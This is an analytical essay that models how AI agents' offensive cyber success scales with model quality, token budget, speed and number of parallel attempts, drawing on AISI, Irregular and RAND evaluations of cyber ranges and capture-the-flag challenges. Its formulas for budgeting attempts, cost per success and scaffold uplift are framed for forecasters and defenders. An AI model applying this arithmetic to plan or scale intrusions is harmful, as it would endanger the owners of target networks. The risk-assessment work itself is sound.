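# Predicting offensive cyber capability from model intelligence, inference speed and number of agents

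## What is being predicted, and from which quantities?

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into, move through or damage computer systems. Language models have begun to supply part of this capability as agents, which are running copies of a model that use software tools and work through tasks step by step. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, cites real cases in which agents carried out significant portions of state-sponsored campaigns on their own, and tries to forecast when agents will run whole campaigns without meaningful human direction. An attacker can get more from agents by using a more intelligent model, running each copy faster, or running more copies. The problem is to predict from these three inputs what the agents could break into, how reliably, how soon and at what cost.

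A cyber operation has several stages, and an agent may be good at some and poor at others. Lockheed Martin divides an operation into seven stages: reconnaissance (learning about the target), weaponization (preparing malicious code), delivery of that code, exploitation (taking advantage of a flaw), installation (securing a lasting foothold), command and control (steering that foothold from outside), and actions on objectives, such as theft or sabotage. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) combine these stages with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used in practice, and look for bottlenecks, the stages that have traditionally required the most time, money or skill. Success at one stage is a poor predictor of success in the whole operation. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested agents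 in 1,148 cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out a multi-step attack, and found a substantial gap between early compromise and sustained compromise, in which the agent has to keep moving from machine to machine.

A forecast can predict three separate things. The first is whether a single hard target falls, which matters most to a spy agency that wants one particular ministry's files. The second is how many targets fall in a week or a month, which matters more to an extortion gang, for whom one paying victim is as good as another. The third is how long an operation takes. Defenders have less time to notice and make repairs when an operation takes an afternoon than when it takes ten days. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measures that fit each of these (success rate, the ability to repeat a task across many targets, and time to completion), but they plan to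 combine the measures into a single "cost differential score". This loses information that is useful to a forecaster, because a change in speed or in the number of agents can alter one outcome without altering another.

### The three inputs

Model intelligence here means how well one agent reasons and acts on a given kind of task with a given token budget. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, roughly a word or part of one. The token budget, B, is the number of tokens one agent may use on one attempt.

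The definition has to include the budget because the same model does better with a larger one. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, treats ability as a function s(x), the score s that an agent reaches after an expenditure x of money, tokens or time. To report a single number, an evaluator can give the score at a fixed expenditure or the expenditure that a fixed score requires. A popular alternative is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The choice matters a great deal unless the curve of s(x) is flat. In *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), one recent model's 80% time horizon on narrow cyber tasks rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million.

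For a particular target, a forecaster wants to use the curve to find p, the probability that one attempt by one agent with budget B succeeds. The security firm Irregular, which worked with AISI on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, proposed measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If retries are independent, the expected cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by p, so $10 attempts that succeed one time in twenty cost an expected $200 per success.

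The other two inputs are easier to pin down. Inference speed, v, is the number of tokens that one agent processes per second. The number of agents, N, is how many run at the same time. Multiply them together and by the time available, and the result is an identity:

total tokens = N × v × time

The product N × v is the throughput, in tokens per second across all agents, provided that v is averaged over the whole period, including time spent waiting for tools to finish. Throughput is an attractive quantity to forecast from, and the security researcher Sean Heelan has argued that it is what will limit attackers. However, N and v can't be chosen independently, because on fixed hardware, running agents faster generally means running fewer of them.

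### Equal throughput, unequal agents

An attacker running 100 agents at 50 tokens a second and one running 10 agents of the same model at 500 both process 5,000 tokens a second, or 432 million a day. The table shows what each could do with those tokens on a short attempt and on one ten times as long.

| | 100 agents at 50 tokens/s | 10 agents at 500 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day, all agents | 432 million | 432 million |
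| Tokens per day, each agent | 4.32 million | 43.2 million |
| Duration of a 4.32-million-token attempt | 24 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Such attempts finished in one day | 100 | 100 |
| Duration of a 43.2-million-token attempt | 10 days | 24 hours |
| Such attempts finished in one day | 0 | 10 |
| Such attempts finished in ten days | 100 | 100 |

Against many easy targets, the two attackers can expect the same number of successes. Each makes N × v × time ÷ B attempts in a given period, and the expected number of successes is p times that, so only the product of N and v matters. The faster agents just finish each attempt sooner. Against a hard target that takes 43 million tokens of continuous work, the comparison depends on the time available. In one day the ten fast agents complete ten attempts, while the hundred slow agents each get a tenth of the way through and complete none, unless the task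 lets them divide the work among themselves. After ten days both attackers have completed a hundred attempts. Equal throughput therefore need not mean equal capability, and much of the difference comes from deadlines, since a defender may notice the intrusion or repair the flaw before the slow agents finish.

A second reason would hold even with unlimited time. Tokens that an agent spends in one long attempt (serial compute) let it explore, notice mistakes and build on what it has found, whereas tokens spread over several attempts or agents (parallel compute) give fresh starts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares one deep attempt with ten shallower ones using the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any attempt solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, splitting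 the tokens raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, it raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse. The comparison covered mathematics, medicine, software and general knowledge but not cyber tasks, and the FrontierMath sample had just twelve problems, so the figures don't transfer directly to cyber tasks. But splitting helped least on the three benchmarks where an agent works in a persistent environment, as an intruder in a network does.

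### Which tokens?

The identity holds only within one kind of token, and it is easy to mix kinds by accident. AISI's token budgets include the tokens that a model reads as well as those it writes, as McFadyen and colleagues explain, while advertised speeds usually count only written tokens. This affects time estimates for AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed the range on less than 30 million tokens. Going by the table, an agent at 50 tokens a second would need a week to use that many, but it might need far less time. If it reads just six tokens for every one that it writes, it passes 30 million in total within a day.

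Agents read far more than they write. At each step, the program around the model sends it the whole history of the task again, so the total input grows with the square of the number of steps, as *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) explains. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens to its history at each of 100 steps ends with a history of 100,000 tokens but has read about 5 million. With twice as many steps, it would have read about 20 million. Evaluators can slow this growth by replacing old steps with a summary, as McFadyen and colleagues did whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens.

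Most of this re-reading is cheap, because providers store their processing of text the model has already seen (a cache) and charge much less to reuse it. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of coding agents that repair software bugs, reads from the cache made up 96% of input volume. The study lists these prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models: $15 for a million tokens written, $3 for a million newly read and $0.30 for a million read from the cache. Because these prices span a fiftyfold range, two runs with equal token totals can differ greatly in cost, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) makes the same point about agents generally. Such runs can also differ in computation, and *Agentic-imodels* (2026) warns against treating cached and fresh tokens as comparable amounts of it. Consistent with this, AISI's average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around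 $10 and its most expensive less than $60, whereas 50 million written tokens at Sonnet 4.5's price would cost $750. A forecaster who takes B from an evaluation and v from a price list therefore has to convert one into the other first, and the ratio of reading to writing varies with the task and with the program that runs the agent.

### Where the split comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar three-way distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), for machines far more capable than people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, though it need not be faster at the work they can do. In less capable systems, these three forms correspond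 respectively to inference speed, number of agents and model intelligence. Bostrom thought the forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is immediately good at, but that each could eventually create the others and so do the same tasks indirectly.

*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to his chapter, compares greater speed with greater numbers. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. Adding people helps when the work can be divided, but they must still communicate. The guide infers that a comparable speed intelligence can do anything a collective one can at least as well, but it also gives a counterexample, which is that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches. This advantage is probably weaker for agents, since N copies of one model share the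 same training and tend to have the same blind spots. The guide also notes that a collective can improve through better organisation as well as more members, and N does not measure organisation.

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead divide uplift into two kinds. Capability uplift is an increase in skill, which lets more actors launch sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift is an increase in the scale and speed of attacks. Roughly, model intelligence provides capability uplift, while N and v together provide throughput uplift. In their tests, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, and they concluded that AI at the time mainly gave attackers speed and scale rather than breakthrough abilities. That conclusion was reasonable in early 2025 but is now out of date. McFadyen and colleagues report that in 2026 a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first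 model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges from end to end.

Capability and throughput also overlap. In AISI's experiment with Irregular, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. The larger budget put hard targets within reach without making the models more intelligent. Extra tokens add throughput when they are spread across more targets, but they add something like capability when one agent can use them all on the same target.

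### What the three quantities leave out

Two attackers with the same model, the same v and the same N can still get very different results, partly because of their scaffolds. A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and may direct several agents. AISI could not say precisely how much of the gains it measured came from the models and how much from the scaffold, but its comparison of several models on the same type of scaffold suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends at least partly on the model. Tools also take time and can cost money, so *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares security agents at fixed cost and separates spending on the model from spending on tools.

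The attacker's chance of success also depends on the access it starts with. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), the attacking agent starts with the network address of an entry point but has no map or passwords for what lies behind it. A real attacker may know less, or may have bought a working password and can skip the opening stages. The same study also puts defender agents into the range, so the attacker's chance of success depends on their intelligence and speed as well as its own. A forecaster who takes a value of p from a range without active defenders and applies it to a network that has them will probably predict too many successes.

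## How does one agent's success depend on its model and its token budget?

Most of the tests that supply values of p have no active defenders. The most common is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which evaluators hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a security weakness and check whether the agent retrieves it. AISI has a suite of 71 such challenges. According to McFadyen and colleagues, they cover skills like web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level challenges. AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeds on 73% of them.

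Scores on other suites have climbed about as steeply. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best score on Cybench, a public suite of 40 challenges, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Public challenges can leak into training data, which inflates scores, so Irregular also keeps a private set. Models scored near zero on its hard tier until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular credits better scaffolds, training data and reasoning for the jump, so forecasters can't attribute all of it to model intelligence.

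An intrusion requires many skills in sequence, whereas a challenge tests only one, so small failure rates compound. An agent that completed each step 95% of the time, without retries, would finish a 32-step attack in only 19% of runs. To finish in 60%, it would need a success rate of about 98.4% per step. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty, but agents do perform worse on long operations than on single challenges in tests. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex did well on bounded tasks but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which tests longer operations. Frontier systems tested in *AgentCyberRange* (2026) could exploit real web vulnerabilities and make progress through business-like networks, but their results varied a lot from run to run and they struggled with the long chains of steps that follow a break-in.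 Scores from cyber ranges are therefore better evidence than challenge scores for predicting whole operations, although far fewer range scores are available.

### Success as a curve over tokens

Evaluators don't need a separate experiment for every token budget. McFadyen and colleagues used data in which each model attempted each challenge five times with a limit of 50 million tokens, and they noted how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. The score at any smaller budget t is the share of runs that had already succeeded by then:

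S(t) = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ × 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here n is the number of runs, sᵢ is 1 if run i eventually succeeded and 0 otherwise, κᵢ is the number of tokens it had used when it succeeded, and 1(κᵢ ≤ t) is 1 if κᵢ is at most t and 0 otherwise. In these runs, an automatic verifier told the agent whether it had found the flag. An intruder often gets an equally clear signal, such as whether a stolen password works, but some goals are harder to check.

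On AISI's challenges, the success rate rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. In an example AISI gives, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which is a little over 5 points per doubling.

Suppose that the success rate p follows a straight line of this kind, p = a + b ln B, where B is the token budget, and that each attempt uses its whole budget. The tokens spent per success are then B ÷ p, which is lowest when p equals b, the gain in p when the budget grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). In AISI's example b is about 8 percentage points, so attempts of about 3 million tokens use the fewest tokens per success, 37 million, even though only 8% of them succeed. Attempts of 50 million tokens use 167 million per success. AISI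 and Irregular found the same general shape when they plotted cost per success on difficult challenges. It fell as the budget rose and then climbed, because the extra tokens went increasingly to runs that had already gone wrong.

The line is an average over many challenges, including the roughly 8% that AISI's models solved only above 10 million tokens, so a small budget isn't always the better choice. An extortion gang may do best with short attempts, moving to another target after each failure. But a spy agency with one target needs the curve for that target, where the chance of success may be zero until the budget reaches tens of millions of tokens. Whether to split a large budget among several attempts on the same target is a separate question that depends on how similar the attempts are.

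Forecasters also need to know where the curve flattens. McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of tokens before the limit and called a curve flat if it rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On the challenges, all ten models were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens. On AISI's range The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at the limit of 100 million. The oldest model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, seemed unable to get any further, while the newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off because it had already completed most of the range.

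Evidence from outside cybersecurity suggests that an attacker's success will at best rise in a straight line, by the same amount for each tenfold increase in tokens. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems kept producing better solutions on four benchmarks as their budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but past a certain point each tenfold increase helped less than the one before. If hacking agents behave the same way, extending a straight line far beyond the tested budgets will overestimate their success.

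### The range study

AISI's main evidence on long attacks comes from its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges at several token budgets. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack that ends with the theft of data from a protected company database. The other is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. Both networks are small and undefended, and the agent starts with initial access.

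Newer models got further on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the steps completed by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. An operator can get this improvement without technical skill by paying for longer runs. The best single run on The Last Ones completed 22 steps. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps out of 7, and none got past the third step.

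These results went out of date within months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of p. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83% for 6 successes and from about 11% to 60% for 3, so the figures don't establish that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5 at this task. Ability can also differ between snapshots of the same model. AISI got Mythos Preview's results from a later snapshot, which did better than the one it tested first.

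*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) concludes that autonomous intrusion into a weakly defended business network is no longer limited to a few closed models. The paper discusses a joint British and American assessment, published in July 2026, that used a 32-step corporate network. Its conclusion fits the short lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier.

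### Can tokens replace intelligence?

The range results allow a rough estimate of how many tokens an older model would need to match a newer one. No model gained more than 59% from a tenfold increase in its budget, so Opus 4.6, which averaged 9.8 steps on 10 million tokens, gained at most 5.8 steps. To average all 32 it would need another 22.2 steps, which at that rate takes 3.8 tenfold increases:

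10 million × 10^(22.2 ÷ 5.8) ≈ 70 billion tokens

Mythos Preview, released two months after Opus 4.6, completed the range on budgets of at most 100 million tokens, around 700 times less.

A target of 32 steps is a little unfair to Opus 4.6, because it would have to finish every run to average that many, and Mythos Preview did not. A target of 28 steps lowers the estimate to about 14 billion tokens, still well over a hundred times what Mythos Preview had. Both estimates extend a line far outside the data. The true number could be lower if Opus 4.6 was stuck at a few obstacles and would have moved quickly once past them, but there are better reasons to think it would be higher. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for the 22 steps of the best run and 14 hours for the whole range, so the last ten steps would take about 48 minutes each on average, compared with 16 minutes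 for the earlier ones. And if the line bends downwards, as the lines for agents in general seem to do, Opus 4.6 might never finish.

Time would limit an attacker with the weaker model more than money would. At AISI's average of about $10 for a run with a 50-million-token limit, 70 billion tokens would cost about $14,000, which a government could easily afford. But an agent that uses 30 million tokens a day, as in the earlier example, would need more than six years. Even an agent that wrote 50 tokens a second and read 100 for each one it wrote would need about five months. Running more copies wouldn't shorten the wait unless they could divide the attack between them.

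Over smaller gaps between models, trading tokens for intelligence works much better for the attacker. At the rate Opus 4.6 gains steps from extra tokens, the 8.1 steps that separate it from GPT-4o would take a budget about 25 times larger, which an attacker can easily afford. The rate is far worse when starting from GPT-4o, which completed so few steps that a 59% gain adds only one. It would need about eight tenfold increases in budget, or a hundred million times more tokens, to catch up with Opus 4.6. There is therefore no single exchange rate between tokens and intelligence. Tokens substitute reasonably well when the target is just beyond what the model can already do, but very poorly when the model fails near the start.

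McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many tokens it writes to solve them. On AISI's cyber challenges, newer models improved in all three, most of all on the harder tasks. A larger budget can raise an older model's reach and reliability up to a point, but it doesn't make the model more efficient. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, so a forecaster who knows only that a model is newer can't be sure it will do better against a particular system.

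### Time horizons

To estimate a time horizon, evaluators fit an S-shaped curve that relates success to the time a task takes a person. In its simplest form, the curve is

p(h) = 1 ÷ (1 + (h ÷ H)^k)

where h is the human time for the task, H is the horizon at 50% success and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives a horizon of H × (1/4)^(1/k). If k is 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of only 2. Studies that use different success rates can therefore report very different horizons for the same model.

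AISI uses 80% and normally limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. With these settings, Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI had timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it calculated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept the second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

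Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit group that grew out of Sean Peters's work, has made independent estimates. Peters had earlier tried the method on five sets of cyber tasks in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), which he called a rough research note. The later Lyptus study had better human data. It drew on ten professional security practitioners, according to Peters's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. The study's main results, taken from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, appear below with AISI's.

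| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, models since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Peters's research note, July 2025 | about 5 months | about 5 times |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024, as AISI calculated | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

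The recent growth rates are fairly close, but the horizons differ widely. Peters's note put the 50% horizon of the best mid-2025 models at 6 minutes, while Lyptus put that of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026, at about 3 hours with 2 million tokens. That is a thirtyfold rise in about seven months, whereas a doubling time of 5 months would give less than a threefold rise. Some of the difference may be real acceleration, but much of it probably comes from the change in tasks and human timings. A forecaster can use horizons to follow progress within one study, but should be wary of reading them as the length of attack a model can carry out.

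AISI's doubling times also depend on the token limit. For the best current models, AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthens the 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger limit. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9, and the horizon would grow seventeenfold in a year instead of sixfold. A government that followed only the trend at the smaller limit would be late to anticipate what attackers with larger token budgets could do.

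The 14-hour estimate is less certain than it looks because it exceeds the longest task AISI had tested, which takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks in the suite take 8 hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. These results are hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of 2 hours at the same limit, though AISI seems to take the 2-hour figure from a trend fitted to several models, which would explain part of the gap. The suite is now too easy to measure the best models, and AISI is building harder tests.

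### How tokens grow with the length of the task

If long tasks always needed more tokens in a predictable way, a forecaster could estimate the budget for an attack that no one has tested. AISI looked for such a rule in 78 of its cyber challenges and 211 of METR's software tasks. For each task it took the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it and compared that number with how long the task takes a skilled person. The points scatter widely around a power law:

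tokens = c × (human time)^e

where c is a constant. AISI gives the exponent e as roughly 0.7–1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes twice as long needs twice the tokens, and with 0.7 it needs 1.6 times as many.

AISI's examples don't fit these exponents. It says a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies the time by 60 and the tokens by about a thousand, which implies an exponent of about 1.7. Going from an hour to a 40-hour working week implies about 1.9. A loose reading of "thousands" and "millions" can only just bring the exponent down to 1, and not to 0.7. AISI may have fitted human time as a power of tokens, rather than tokens as a power of human time. The exponent for tokens would then be between 1.0 and 1.4, which is closer to the examples. AISI lists the underlying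 analysis as forthcoming, so the exponent is still unsettled.

The time horizons provide a rough check on the power law's exponent. Twenty times as many tokens made the frontier horizon seven times longer, which implies an exponent of about 1.5. The model whose horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours implies about 1.7. These exponents can differ from the published one because they describe the tokens an agent needs to succeed 80% of the time, whereas the power law describes the successful run that used the fewest tokens. An attacker who wants to be fairly sure of success should probably plan with the higher exponents. The published exponent may also be too low because the data include only solved tasks, which leaves out long tasks that needed more tokens than any agent was allowed.

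The next table shows how much this matters for The Last Ones and for operations ten and a hundred times as long. For The Last Ones, it uses AISI's newer estimate of 20 human hours and the minimum of 30 million tokens. The times assume one agent that uses 30 million tokens a day.

| Exponent | Tokens for 200 human hours | Time for one agent | Tokens for 2,000 human hours | Time for one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
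| 0.7 | 150 million | 5 days | 750 million | 25 days |
| 1.0 | 300 million | 10 days | 3 billion | 100 days |
| 1.5 | 950 million | 1 month | 30 billion | 2.7 years |
| 1.7 | 1.5 billion | 7 weeks | 75 billion | 7 years |

For an operation that would take a person five working weeks, the budgets in the table differ by a factor of ten, and even the largest would cost only about $300 at AISI's average rate. For one that would take a person a year, a single agent could finish within a month or take most of a decade, depending on the exponent. No one has tested an agent on a cyber task of that length. The nearest evidence is from MirrorCode, a software test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode work that would take a human engineer weeks. All the estimates in the table also assume that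 the model is capable of completing the operation. Opus 4.6 didn't finish The Last Ones with a budget of more than 30 million tokens.

### What the scaffold and the operator add

Attackers who can't get a better model can still raise the success rate of the one they have. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested a fairly weak model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, on 36 challenges from a competition for high-school students, where it succeeded on 58% of single attempts. They then tried five kinds of improvement that needed no outside help, ranging from extra attempts to retraining the model on its own successes. With 8 hours of computing on one high-end chip, costing less than $36, the best improvement raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, from about 21 of the 36 challenges to at least 29.

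Part of that gain comes from comparing several tries with a baseline of one. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on its own computer, from those that a failed attempt changes, such as an account that locks after too many wrong passwords. The large gain applies to the first kind. Against a target that allows only one chance, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand on practice material, which takes more computing and brought smaller gains on this budget. The challenges were easy and the model is far behind current ones, so the 40% won't carry over to a modern agent. Even so, a published value of p describes a model in one scaffold, and a motivated attacker may do noticeably better with the same model.

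Two studies by the American research organisation RAND show how much results can change when the model and the scaffold improve together. In the first, people had the best chatbots of August 2025 and eight hours to work on a set of capture-the-flag challenges. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference to their results, and even technically skilled participants almost never solved the harder challenges. In the second, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running its models as agents, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Their instructions contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

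Both the model and the way it was used changed between 2025 and 2026, so the difference can't be attributed to eight months of progress in model intelligence alone. The participants in 2025 had to carry out the chatbot's advice themselves, while in 2026 the model used the tools directly and saw the results. To separate the two effects, RAND would have to run an August 2025 model in Claude Code, or give people a 2026 model as a plain chatbot. The combined effect may be more useful for predicting what an unskilled attacker can do, since such an attacker can now get both the newer model and direct tool use by installing one program.

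Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had left behind on the same target, which saved it time and money. An agent attacking a system that was only partly repaired after an earlier intrusion may therefore succeed with fewer tokens than one would expect from any benchmark.

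## What do independent parallel attempts add?

An attacker who can't raise p can still make more attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

GPT-5.5, for example, completed AISI's range The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate p is 30%, the chance that at least one of ten independent parallel attempts succeeds is 97%, because 0.7^10 is about 0.03. The 95% confidence interval for p runs from 11% to 60%, which would put that chance between 69% and almost 100%.

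When every attempt has the same probability p of success, each extra attempt raises the overall chance of success by less than the one before. With p at 0.3, the first attempt adds 30 percentage points and the tenth about 1. A 95% chance of success takes ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) attempts, or about 3 ÷ p when p is small. That is 9 attempts if p is 0.3 and about 300 if p is 0.01. Running the attempts in parallel is quicker but uses more tokens. With p at 0.3, an attacker who made up to ten attempts in turn and stopped at the first success would make 3.2 on average.

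The formula assumes that p doesn't depend on what happens in the other attempts, so it doesn't cover agents that share what they find.

### Why real curves flatten

The formula describes one target with a known p. Evaluators usually report an average over many targets, and a forecaster who puts that average into the formula will predict too many successes. If p is 0.3 on half the targets and zero on the rest, the average is 0.15, and the formula gives an 80% success rate across targets after ten attempts. The true figure is 49%, and it can't exceed 50% however many attempts are made. The table compares three groups of targets with the same average success rate per attempt.

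| Attempts per target | p is 0.15 on every target | p is 0.3 on half, zero on the rest | p spread evenly from 0 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 5 | 56% | 42% | 51% |
| 10 | 80% | 49% | 70% |
| 20 | 96% | 50% | 84% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% | 97% |

Real results look more like the last two columns. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open-weight model 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. The share of bugs fixed at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, well above the 43% that the best system of the time fixed with one attempt. If p had been 0.159 on every bug, five attempts would have fixed 58% of them, but they actually fixed about 30%. The Pythia models, a family of small and fairly old models, solved none of a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000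 attempts at each.

Brown and colleagues found that the improvement often follows a power law. In the notation that later work uses, it is

−ln(average success rate) ≈ a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants for a given model and set of problems. Once most problems have been solved, the left-hand side is roughly the share that remains unsolved. This is puzzling, because on any single problem the chance of failure is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially and so much faster than a power law.

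Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the power law in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* by reanalysing the Pythia models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average followed a power law because the problems differed so much in difficulty. After N attempts, a model has probably solved the problems on which p is well above 1/N, and most of the remaining failures are on problems with smaller p. The average therefore improves only as fast as the model solves these harder problems.

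Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this is the only way to get such a power law, under mild conditions. If the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like C × p^(b − 1), then for large N

−ln(average success rate) ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, a standard extension of the factorial. The last column of the table is a simple case. Its density is constant at 1 ÷ 0.3, so b is 1 and the formula predicts that about 3.3% of targets will remain after 100 attempts, which matches the table. When b is 1, an attacker has to double the number of attempts to halve the number of targets left standing. If more of the targets were very hard and b were 0.5, it would need four times as many.

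The theorem doesn't account for a block of targets on which p is exactly zero, and a few attempts can't distinguish zero from merely small. In the AISI data that McFadyen and colleagues used, five failures out of five would still happen 5% of the time if p were as high as 45%. It takes about 300 straight failures to rule out a p of 1% with the same confidence. A model can also score zero because of its provider's safeguards. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at hacking challenges before using a single tool. More attempts wouldn't have helped, but the result doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

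A forecaster can make more accurate predictions by estimating the whole distribution of p instead of extending the average curve. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the success rates of individual problems, counting how many problems had no successes, and then use it to calculate the average success rate for any N. On artificial data where the exponent b was known, this cut the relative error in estimating b by about a factor of ten compared with fitting a straight line to the curve. Applying the method to cyberattacks would require repeated attempts on a large, realistic sample of targets.

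### Cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* calculates the cost per success for two of the company's own challenges. When retries are independent, this is the cost of one attempt divided by p, its probability of success. A leading model exploited a misused cryptographic scheme in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. In a harder challenge, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Irregular concludes that challenges like these should count as practically solved, even though a success rate of 2% or 4% sounds reassuring.

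The expected cost is an average, so an attacker who wants to be fairly sure of success has to budget for more. On the cryptographic challenge, $224 pays for about 59 attempts and a 64% chance of success, while a 95% chance takes 175 attempts and about $670. The average is also hard to measure when successes are rare. A rate of 4.16% matches one success in 24 runs. If that is its source, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be anything from $190 to $38,000.

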